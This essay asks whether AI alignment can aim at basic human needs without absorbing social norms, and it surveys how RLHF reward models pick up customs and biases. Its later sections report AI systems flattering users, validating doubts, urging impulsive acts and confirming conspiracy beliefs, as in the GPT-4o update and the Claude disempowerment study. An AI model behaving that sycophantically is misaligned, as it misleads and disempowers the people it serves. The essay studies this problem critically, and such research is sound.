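# Basic human needs as a target for AI, and whether social norms can be left out

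## Needs, preferences and social norms

Value alignment is research on making AI systems act in accordance with human values. In practice, developers mostly infer those values from preferences. People compare two outputs, and developers train the system to produce more of the kind people pick. But people's preferences reflect their customs, so a system that learns the preferences also learns the customs. One proposed remedy is to aim instead at basic human needs, a short list of things such as food, health and safety that everyone must have. Supporters of this approach reason that starvation, for example, is bad everywhere, even though customs differ from place to place.

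A woman whose wedding is three weeks away asks an AI assistant for a crash diet because she wants to lose eight kilograms by then. During those weeks, she needs enough food and sleep to stay well. Her family and friends expect a slim bride in a fitted dress. Nobody has ordered her to lose weight, but she remembers what her aunts said about how the last bride looked.

How the assistant handles her request depends on its value specification, the definition of a good outcome or good conduct that an AI system is given. The specification may be a reward function (a formula that scores outcomes), a reward model (a second model, trained on human comparisons, that scores the assistant's outputs) or a written document.

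### Six things an assistant could aim at

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sorts the possible targets into six. They come apart quickly once the bride is the user.

| Target | What the assistant does for the bride |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes the eight-kilogram diet, because she asked for it |
| Expressed intentions | Works out that she wants to look and feel good on the day, and helps with that |
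| Revealed preferences | Infers what she favours from how she has behaved, including the diets she has tried before |
| Informed preferences | Gives her the plan she would choose if she knew the facts about rapid weight loss and reasoned well |
| Interest or well-being | Does what is best for her, objectively speaking |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, as some person or society defines that |

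Gabriel finds problems with all of them. Instructions can be taken too literally, as when King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for. Intentions are a better guide, but a person's intentions can be bad, and understanding them may require knowledge of the culture, institutions and practices that give that person's words their meaning. An assistant that had never heard of wedding photographs would misunderstand the bride. So an assistant may need to know about social norms, as facts about her situation, before any question of morality arises.

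Revealed preferences, the ones a person shows by choosing, face the most objections. Many different reward functions fit the same observed behaviour, so inferring preferences from it is unreliable, and everyday choices tell an observer little about rare situations such as emergencies. People also prefer things that harm them. They have preferences about how other people should live, such as what a bride should weigh, and these count too unless something filters them out. Preferences can also be adaptive, meaning that they have shrunk or shifted to fit poor or restricted circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had a life of misfortune may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than the fortunate do. A system that satisfies an adaptive preference does not improve the person's circumstances.

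Correcting preferences for ignorance can still leave harmful ones in place. On the view Gabriel takes from David Hume, a person can be fully informed and reason well about how to achieve their ends, yet have any goal, even a self-destructive one. The bride could read every study on rapid weight loss and still want to lose the eight kilograms.

Needs belong under the fifth heading, interest or well-being. Gabriel's examples include food, housing, good health, bodily safety, schooling, ties with other people, control over one's own life and self-worth. He thinks people disagree about these less than they disagree about what it is rational to want. That seems right about the broad categories but less obviously right about what falls under them, since two people can agree that self-worth matters and have very different ideas of what a person should be ashamed of. Gabriel regards the interest-based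 target as incomplete because it provides no way to weigh one person's interests against another's or to decide whose interests count, and it may overlook things such as the value of the natural world. He ends up favouring principles, which can combine a person's own direction with limits on harm.

He still treats human interests as a rough boundary condition on acceptable use, in that AI should not act to their detriment. This fits what he calls a minimalist conception of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes. A maximalist conception looks for the correct or best scheme. A short list of basic needs is an obvious candidate for the minimalist scheme, but the case for it is much weaker if it is meant to cover everything AI should do.

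### What the field does in practice

Alignment researchers seldom draw distinctions this fine. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four much-cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treated value alignment as a central concern. Two reviewers read each paper against a common set of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) did name a group, stating that their procedure aligned the language model GPT-3 to the stated preferences of specific people, mostly their labellers and researchers.

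Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the papers that cite them were likely to work with preferences. The 82% therefore describes that line of research better than it describes alignment research as a whole. The readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value at all, but their kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.22, so the 79% is a rough figure. The overall picture would hold even if that figure were off by a good deal.

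The review builds on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which argues that preferences fail to capture what human values mean and that expected utility theory, the standard mathematics of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, which moves towards social norms. The needs proposal starts from much the same criticism of preferences but tries to move away from norms.

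### Needing and wanting

Claims about need have the standard form "A needs X in order to Y". "The bride needs to lose eight kilograms in order to fit into the dress" has that form, and so does "the bride needs food in order to stay alive". The political theorist Brian Barry concluded that the word "need" adds nothing of its own and that everything of interest is in Y. If Y is silly or wicked, so is the claim, as when an arsonist needs a match in order to burn down a house.

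The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* presents the philosopher David Wiggins's reply to this view, which is that some need claims have their purpose built in. It is fair to ask what Mary needs a hat for, but bizarre to ask what a baby needs its diaper changed for. Claims like the one about the baby concern things human beings must have to avoid harm, and "avoiding harm" is part of what "need" means in them. The basic needs that matter for AI are therefore the things a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not she wants them.

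Wiggins's reply successfully defends the word "need", but Barry still has a point that matters to anyone writing a value specification. The reply replaces Y with avoiding harm, so someone has to define harm. If looking heavy in the photographs counts as a serious harm, the crash diet is a need again. Philosophers' rival definitions of basic need differ largely in how they define harm.

What people want can differ from what they need. The bride wants the crash diet, which she does not need, and would rather not have the regular meals she does need. The encyclopedia gives the example of small children, whose eating shows that they do not want what they need. But wants and needs often overlap, since hungry people generally want food, and this overlap is why records of what people choose might reveal what they need.

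A sceptic could argue that a need may just be a desire that society has come to expect people to be able to satisfy. People once merely wanted refrigerators, central heating and internet access, and many now call them needs. If so, a system aimed at needs would still be aimed at social norms, but would follow them with a delay.

The usual answer distinguishes the need from its satisfier, the particular good, service or practice that meets the need in a given place. Rice meets the need for food in one country and bread meets it in another. Everyone needs protection from environmental hazards, but sensible precautions for Inuit differ from those for people living where mosquitoes carry disease. On this view the refrigerator is a recent satisfier of the old need for safe food. The answer works well for refrigerators but less well for the internet. A person without internet access may suffer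 mainly because everyone else has moved their business online, in which case the harm depends on what other people do.

### What makes something a social norm

A social norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri says she brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does, but would not ask for a salary that matches her education if her co-workers went by seniority. Both are regular patterns of behaviour, but only the pay rule is a norm. When groups enforce their norms, they do so informally, through anything from gossip to ostracism, which is one difference between norms and laws.

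The same test works on the bride. If she would no longer want to lose the eight kilograms once she believed that other brides did not diet and that nobody would think less of her for not dieting, her preference is conditional on the norm. A record of her choice would show that she picked the diet, but not the expectations her choice depended on. The sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that norms go deeper and become part of people's own motives from infancy onwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports a fair amount of evidence against his version as a general theory, since norms can change quickly and people often act against the standards they profess. But it makes little difference for preference data which account is right, because in both the norm has shaped the choice before anyone records it.

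Some norms are candidates for removal because they are contingent, meaning they could have been different without people being worse off. The colour of a wedding dress is a fair example, and the expectation that brides be thin is a better one, since people would probably be better off without it. Norms of promise-keeping and reciprocity seem to be weaker candidates, because groups that lose them lose the cooperation that goes with them, although the details of who owes what to whom may still be contingent.

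Sorting norms in this way requires a prior view of what makes people worse off. If the measure is whether their preferences are satisfied, the aunts' disappointment counts as a loss, and hardly any norm that people are fond of counts as contingent. Many more norms count as contingent if the measure is needs, but the sorting then relies on the same account of needs that it was supposed to help refine.

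### Two meanings of "thin"

People who want AI to aim at needs generally want a thin account of them, meaning a short, general list that anyone could accept whatever their culture or idea of a good life. The model for this is John Rawls's theory of justice. In his thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, people choose the principles of justice for their society without knowing their own place in it, their religion or their plans. They must still want something in order to choose. Rawls's thin theory of the good specifies what they want without drawing on the principles of justice they have yet to choose, whereas what he calls a "full" theory draws on those principles. The thin theory gives a list of primary goods that any rational person should want whatever their plan of life: rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and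 wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

Primary goods are all-purpose means, which are different from needs. Sen objected that two people with equal shares of them may have very different needs, as when one of them is disabled. Still, the last item on the list is instructive for anyone who hopes to write a thin account of needs. The social bases of self-respect are the features of institutions that let people feel that others respect them and that their aims are worth pursuing. This category applies to every society, but the features that belong in it depend on each society's history and culture.

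Philosophers also call single concepts "thin". "Good", "wrong" and "ought" are thin because they evaluate but barely describe. Thick concepts, such as "cruel", "tactful" and "courageous", do both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of calling Jane courageous, which both praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. Thick concepts take their content from a shared way of life, so an outsider may not know where to apply them.

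An account of needs can be thin in Rawls's sense and still contain many thick concepts. Almost everyone would accept a short list that included "decent housing" and "dignified care", but they would disagree about which homes are decent and what care is dignified.

Alignment researchers have added to the confusion over the word "thin". Smart and colleagues call a treatment of values thin when it is purely instrumental and calculative, and thick when it describes values in their social setting. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports a related usage in which thin values are superficial and have little justification. In these papers "thin" is a criticism, whereas for a needs theorist it is close to praise. The word was hard to apply consistently even within the review, whose readers classed 66% of the papers as thin and 3% as thick but agreed with one another on that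 question only 53% of the time.

### Encoding a norm and conditioning on one

A specification can encode a norm by rewarding the system for conformity itself. It can instead condition on the norm, so that the system uses it as a fact about someone's circumstances when working out what would meet her needs.

An assistant whose specification encodes the slimness norm treats a thinner bride as a better outcome. An assistant that conditions on the norm treats the aunts' views as a fact about her situation, like the wedding date. It might suggest letting out the dress, making a few meal changes that are safe over three weeks, or having something to say when the remarks begin. If the relatives stopped caring overnight, the first assistant would still recommend weight loss, while the second would drop the subject.

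Without such a change, it can be hard to tell from a transcript which kind of assistant wrote it. If the family would really shun a heavier bride, and she needs their company, an assistant that aims only to meet her needs may also help her lose some weight. Conditioning also has a drawback. On Bicchieri's account, a norm lasts because people see others conform and expect them to continue. An assistant that helps each bride satisfy her aunts gives the next bride's aunts more evidence that brides conform.

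Whether AI can aim at needs and leave out social norms depends on three separate questions. Can a system learn needs from preference data when the people making the choices were following norms? Can anyone define needs without relying on norms, given that the definition must specify what counts as harm? And could an assistant use a norm-free definition, if one existed, to decide what to do for a particular person? The answers may differ. A nutritionist can work out how much protein a bride needs without knowing her family's customs. But a record of what brides eat before their weddings would be a poor source for that figure, and an assistant would need more than the figure to decide what she should eat at her family's table.

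## How reward models absorb social norms

Developers who train an assistant on people's preferences mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They choose prompts, sample several answers to each from a language model, and ask human raters to compare the answers. They fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the assistant to write answers that score well. Social norms can enter at every step, including those that don't involve raters.

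### From prompts to comparisons

The choice of prompts limits what raters can express. A rater who compares answers about spreadsheets reveals nothing about how she thinks a family should treat a dying parent. *Value Imprint* (2024), an early audit of the values in RLHF datasets, found that information seeking and wisdom or knowledge were the most common, while prosocial and pro-democratic values were underrepresented. This may be partly because people mostly ask chatbots for information. Such data gives a reward model little information about how people should treat each other, so its scores on those questions probably depend more on the language model it started from.

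Raters can choose only among the sampled answers, which narrows the data further. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some raters would prefer an answer that draws on the user's faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the sampled answers are secular, the first group cannot record its preference, and recruiting more devout raters does not help.

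To see how common this is, the researchers asked 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among four answers to everyday prompts. Three of the four answers spanned a dimension of values, such as traditional to secular-rational, or "survival" (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models in English. The models' average scores fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side, in a region that matches only 41% of people's preference scores. When the researchers sampled sets of four answers from a model in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one.

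Survival values are an outlook rather than a need, but the 30% figure still matters for the needs proposal, because raters can hardly reward attention to material security if the answers they see seldom show any. The models were able to write such answers. When the researchers asked a single model for four responses that represent diverse values, the two figures rose to 60% and 53%. Without that change, standard training methods could not learn either dimension even from PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Kirk and colleagues with a demographically balanced group of raters, because its answers were too alike.

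Social norms also enter through the instructions given to raters. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters looked for the more helpful and honest answer in one half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. "Harmless" is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. A rater who sees two answers to a fifteen-year-old's question about contraception must decide whether the frank or the evasive one is harmful, and she will decide partly by the standards she grew up with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that developers then treat such verdicts as all-things-considered preferences, although raters reached them under one particular norm.

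### One number per answer

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes how often people choose one answer over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores mean that people choose A half the time, and a gap of 2 means that they choose it 88% of the time. To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice they minimise the average, over all comparisons, of

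−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A reward model is trained on pairs of answers, with a loss that is close to zero when the chosen answer already scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong. The loss takes into account the prompt, the two answers and which one won, but not the rater's reason. One rater may choose an answer to a bereaved user because it would help him sleep, another because it mentions a mourning custom she keeps herself, and a third because she thinks people would disapprove of the alternative. All three choices raise the answer's score in the same way. The model therefore encodes the norm even if some raters treated it only as a fact about the user's circumstances. It can learn to score conformity higher when the prompt mentions a strict family, but only if the training prompts contain such details and the raters respond to them.

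A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose two answers serve the bereaved user's need for rest and company equally well, but answer A also tells him to observe the customary mourning period. For 70% of raters, conformity is worth +2 on the reward scale. The other 30% dislike the custom, and for them it is worth −2. Raters in the first group choose A with probability σ(2) = 0.881 and raters in the second with probability σ(−2) = 0.119. The pooled choice rate is

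0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.65

A Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.63 produces this rate. No rater values conformity at 0.63, but the data would be the same if every rater mildly liked the custom and valued it at 0.63.

Now add comparisons in which the answers differ only in how well they meet the need, and suppose that all raters agree on these, so that one unit of need satisfaction earns one unit of reward. A reward model that adds the two parts together will score a conforming answer above any non-conforming answer that serves the need less than 0.63 units better. The trained system will therefore give up as much as 0.63 units of need satisfaction to conform. This estimate is on the low side for raters who face the trade-off directly. In that case a majority would go on choosing the conforming answer until it fell about 1.17 units behind on need, because most of the 70% would still think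 the custom worth it. (The example also assumes that raters know what the user needs and vote for it, which they may not do even when the need is their own.)

### Raters who disagree

The example has only two answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens with many. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as her religion, her income or her reading of the instructions. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives:

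BC(a) = the average of P(a preferred to b) over all alternatives b

Reward models score answers much as some elections score candidates, who gain points for every rival that a voter ranks below them. An answer's score depends on how many rivals it beats and only indirectly on how strongly people prefer it. One example is a chatbot that helps American high-school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but the poorer students lose the information they need to see how they could afford college.

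Averaging each answer's value across students would have kept the grant in, because the poorer students gain so much from it. But the paper also proves that no method can always recover these averages from comparisons alone. The fitted order does match the order of the averages when raters' individual differences are distributed in the same way around every answer. Social norms are unlikely to meet this condition, because raters who disagree about mourning will agree about most answers and split over the ones that mention it.

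The Borda result also means that an answer's count depends on which alternatives it competes with, so the narrow samples that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found can affect the ranking as well as limit it. It also means that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. A rater who cares a great deal about the mourning custom could vote against every answer that omits it, however good the rest of the advice, and move the scores further toward her view than honest votes would.

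As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. One version fits a mean and a variance, and another fits a probability for each of several score levels. From either version they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains. Hidden context accounts for the rest. They tested this on HH-RLHF by mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness halves without labelling which was which. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected that the raters were following different instructions.

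Using the ranges also reduced how often the model preferred harmful answers. The researchers collected pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a model into a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. The version with several score levels did so in 13.4% when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range. On ordinary prompts, it picked the more helpful answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

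The method recovers how much people disagree about an answer, but not which people disagreed or whether a custom was the reason. A more serious problem for the needs proposal is that the method can only detect norms that divide the raters. If every rater in the mourning example valued conformity at +2, the fitted gap would be 2 instead of 0.63, and there would be no disagreement to detect. Customs that everyone shares therefore get the largest rewards and are the hardest to find with this method.

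### What the starting model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of that learning survives in the reward model. The researchers had ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. Psychologists had already sorted many of the words into "agency" words about individual achievement, such as "success", and "communion" words about relationships, such as "family". On the positive versions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the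 Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative versions. The difference was of medium size, with a Cohen's d (the gap in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43.

These reward models came from different developers, so differences in their training data could have caused the gap. To test this, the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases with identical comparisons and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through. In their runs, mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even with that many, both still differed from reward models built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. An emphasis on family or freedom is broader than a norm, and one-word answers are a crude test. Still, the experiment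 shows that values in a base model's training text can reach the reward model without passing through any rater.

The base model has a second effect at the last step, when developers train the assistant itself. They normally reward high scores but penalise the assistant for drifting far from its starting model. Christian and colleagues give the solution that this training approximates:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

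The number β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. In the mourning example, suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either answer. With β = 1, the trained assistant gives the conforming answer 65% of the time, the same share as in the pooled votes. With β = 5, it does so 96% of the time, so nearly every user hears about a custom that 30% of raters actively dislike. If the starting model already gave the conforming answer 90% of the time, β = 1 would raise this to about 94%.

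### Audits of reward models

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) contains the most direct test of whether reward models have absorbed social norms. The researchers ran 27 models through several tests and studied five highly ranked ones in depth. One test used Moral Stories, a collection of short situations, each with one action that follows a social norm and one that breaks it. The researchers removed the sentence that states the norm. The five models scored the norm-following action higher in 88% to 95% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

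This is strong evidence of some kind of social knowledge, but it overstates how much of that knowledge is about norms. Each course of action in Moral Stories comes with its consequences, so a reward model could do well by favouring the happier ending. The test also does not separate norms that protect people's needs from norms that are merely customary.

Their results on stereotypes are more mixed. A stereotype is a belief about a group rather than a rule of conduct, but it often supports one, such as the expectation that women take certain jobs. In one test, the reward models scored two continuations of a sentence, one stereotypical and the other its opposite. Skywork-8B, one of the most downloaded reward models, looked neutral overall, scoring the stereotype higher 51% of the time. But it favoured the stereotype in about 64% of gender pairs and 58% of occupation pairs, and the opposite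 in about 57% of race pairs and 60% of religion pairs. (These percentages are converted from the paper's log-odds.) Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the opposite in either category.

The feedback seems to have carried a norm against racial and religious stereotyping but no equally strong norm about gender and work. Ghazaryan and Dönmez think the preference data had this effect, but some of their results don't fit this explanation neatly. In another test, which swapped "he" and "she" in otherwise identical sentences, some models favoured the male version and others the female. The base model used to build a reward model also predicted its avoidance of racial and religious stereotypes better than its benchmark rank did, which fits what Christian and colleagues found.

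Reward models also respond to who the user seems to be. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) had a recent Skywork model score the same answer to prompts that differed only in the user's race or gender. Scores were systematically higher for the white and male versions. This difference alone need not change behaviour, because GRPO, a common training method, compares answers only with others to the same prompt. But for each version of a prompt, the reward model also gave a bonus to answers written for that version, so training would push an assistant to tailor its answers to the user's group. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports a similar problem with reward models for images. Their scores varied with the race and gender of the people shown, in a pattern that mirrored real-world demographics and had little to do with image quality.

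Other researchers worry that reward models have absorbed too little culture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark of 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures. For each prompt, a reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 76.5%. Values were the hardest of the four domains, and results there varied greatly between cultures. Most models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on the substance of the answer.

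The benchmark takes its questions about values from the World Values Survey, which records public opinion by country. A reward model therefore scores well by favouring answers that fit local opinion, which the needs proposal is meant to avoid. A needs-based system could still condition on knowledge of local opinion without rewarding agreement with it. The benchmark does not distinguish a model that has only learned what people in Vietnam tend to think from one that also rewards agreement with them.

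The same study provides some of the best evidence that what a reward model favours carries over to the finished assistant. The researchers trained 17 versions of one language model, each with a different reward model. The reward models' benchmark scores explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the assistants did on separate cultural tests, although GPT-4o, itself trained with human feedback, graded much of the assistants' work.

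In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center surveys to check which Americans' views a language model's answers resembled. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied it to seven open reward models, converting each model's scores for the possible replies into a distribution of opinion. The models varied a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but the ranking of 60 demographic groups by closeness of match was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Telling a model to answer as a member of a given group made little difference.

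That result seems to contradict the secular, self-expressive answers that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found. Elle tested older models and measured scores for survey replies instead of free answers. The method may also matter, because a reward model that gives every reply a similar score will look most like the groups whose opinions are most spread out. Neither study is a good basis for concluding that reward models in general share a particular group's outlook.

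### Putting the principles in writing

Some developers replace the human raters with a language model that compares answers according to written principles. Anthropic published a well-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Replacing the raters might seem to remove any norms that come from them.

But written principles can carry the same norms as comparisons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives written principles that would explain existing comparisons, then uses AI annotators to test how well they do so. If most raters had rewarded the mourning custom, one principle might be that the judge should prefer answers that respect traditional mourning. This improves on a score of 0.63 in one respect, because anyone can read the principle, argue about it and delete it.

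An AI judge's standards are harder to inspect when they aren't written down. In one of the reward schemes *CRISP* (2026) uses for comparison, three AI judges score each answer, one for cultural fit, one for social fit and one for politeness. The cultural judge receives the relevant norm in writing. The other two see only the scenario, the question and the answer, so the politeness judge has to rely on whatever standard of politeness its language model learned in training. Every general principle leaves some standards unstated, and the Moral Stories results suggest that models are good at supplying the missing norms.

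Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose training AI to a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness instead of to people's pooled preferences. They mainly argue that raters reward flattery and familiar errors, so anything fitted to approval will be less accurate and less honest than people say they want. They try to tie each part of the floor to something other than approval, such as forecasting scores for accuracy, and they respond to the charge that the floor is a product of culture. On honesty, however, they compromise. Their assistant writes a sales pitch when asked, because one that lectured people for the request would lose its users, but it refuses to invent a testimonial. They deliberately set its standard of honesty somewhat above that of the surrounding society, so the society's tolerance for exaggeration still influences how strictly the assistant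 applies the rule.

A principle about needs would face the same difficulty. Suppose the principle were to prefer whichever answer better meets the user's basic needs, and the judge applied it to the two answers to the bereaved user. The principle doesn't mention mourning customs, but the judge would have to decide whether a formal mourning period helps to meet the user's need for company. A model that had learned the custom from its training text might count the period as part of caring for the bereaved.

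## Evidence that ratings depart from needs

People can approve of an answer that does nothing for them or even harms them. If this were rare, developers could treat ratings as a rough guide to needs and correct only for the influence of customs. To find out how common it is, researchers have to measure both how much people liked an interaction and how well they fared in that same interaction by some other standard. Several studies since 2025 have tried to do this, and what they show about needs depends on the standard used.

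### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

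OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI went ahead because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users.

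This is good evidence that giving more weight to approval can make a model worse by its developer's standards. It is weaker evidence that ratings depart from needs, because a company can dislike how its model behaves without knowing whether any users were harmed.

OpenAI also gave two explanations that call for different remedies. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces a passage in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The other explanation, in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that 500 million people in every culture use ChatGPT each week, and no single default personality can suit them all. If the second explanation were complete, the company could simply let users choose a personality. If the first matters more, this could backfire, since people who enjoy flattery would choose a personality that flatters them.

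### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem in everyday use of Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it.

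The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three measures. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | How often severe cases occurred |
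|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | The user says she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each measure. The risk was also concentrated in certain subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe on at least one measure, compared with under 1% of those about software.

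These rates are approximate. The AI ratings fell within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

The researchers applied the same measures to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On all three measures, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall baseline. The pattern held in every subject area, so it can't be explained by people rating relationship advice more generously than code.

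Still, the comparison doesn't show that users approved because of the distortion. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful assistant. Many of the severe cases also ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who keep talking for that long are probably satisfied already. The data do support the more modest conclusion that people did not find these conversations unpleasant enough to mark them down, so a developer who relied on thumbs ratings would not detect the distortion.

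### What the preference model rewarded

Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 that most reliably drew one from a model told to be as validating and decisive as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each without those instructions, and another model judged whether each answer supported disempowerment.

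The test used best-of-N sampling, in which researchers draw N answers and keep the one that the preference model scores highest. The share of disempowering answers among those kept would rise with N if the model tended to score them above other answers, and fall if it tended to score them below. The share changed little as N grew.

This gap is smaller than the one the thumbs data suggested. The preference model did not strongly favor disempowering responses, but training with this model would not remove the problem. The prompts were artificial and chosen to provoke bad answers, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. The judge was also inconsistent, sometimes treating identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "you know best".

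The paper's appendix includes pairs of answers in which the preference model scored the disempowering one higher. In one, a user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by early afternoon and is too tired to think, so she asks the assistant to decide for her. In the first answer, the assistant tells her to stop and eat immediately, then work for 45 minutes. In the second, it also recommends food, but adds that she knows her own body and that continuing would also be valid if her work were going well. The preference model scored the first answer 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, they imply that people would choose the first answer about 73% of the time.

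The judge classed the first answer as disempowering because it took the decision out of her hands. But it serves her basic needs at least as well as the second, and possibly better, since she needs to eat and the first answer doesn't suggest otherwise. In another pair, a divorcing father asks what to do about his crying daughter. Only the answer that the judge classed as disempowering tells him to find a therapist for them both. These pairs show that an answer can fail the disempowerment test while serving a need well. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

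### Companions that people want more and like less

The Claude study was observational, but Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran an experiment that measured approval and well-being separately. They made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". To do this, they used different amounts of a steering vector, a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to make it behave in a certain way. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and disclosed more about themselves over time.

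A census-representative sample of 2,028 British adults each talked to one randomly chosen version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or government policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation.

At first people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and had come to like the cold ones more. A developer who collected ratings only after a first conversation would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy a warm assistant a month later.

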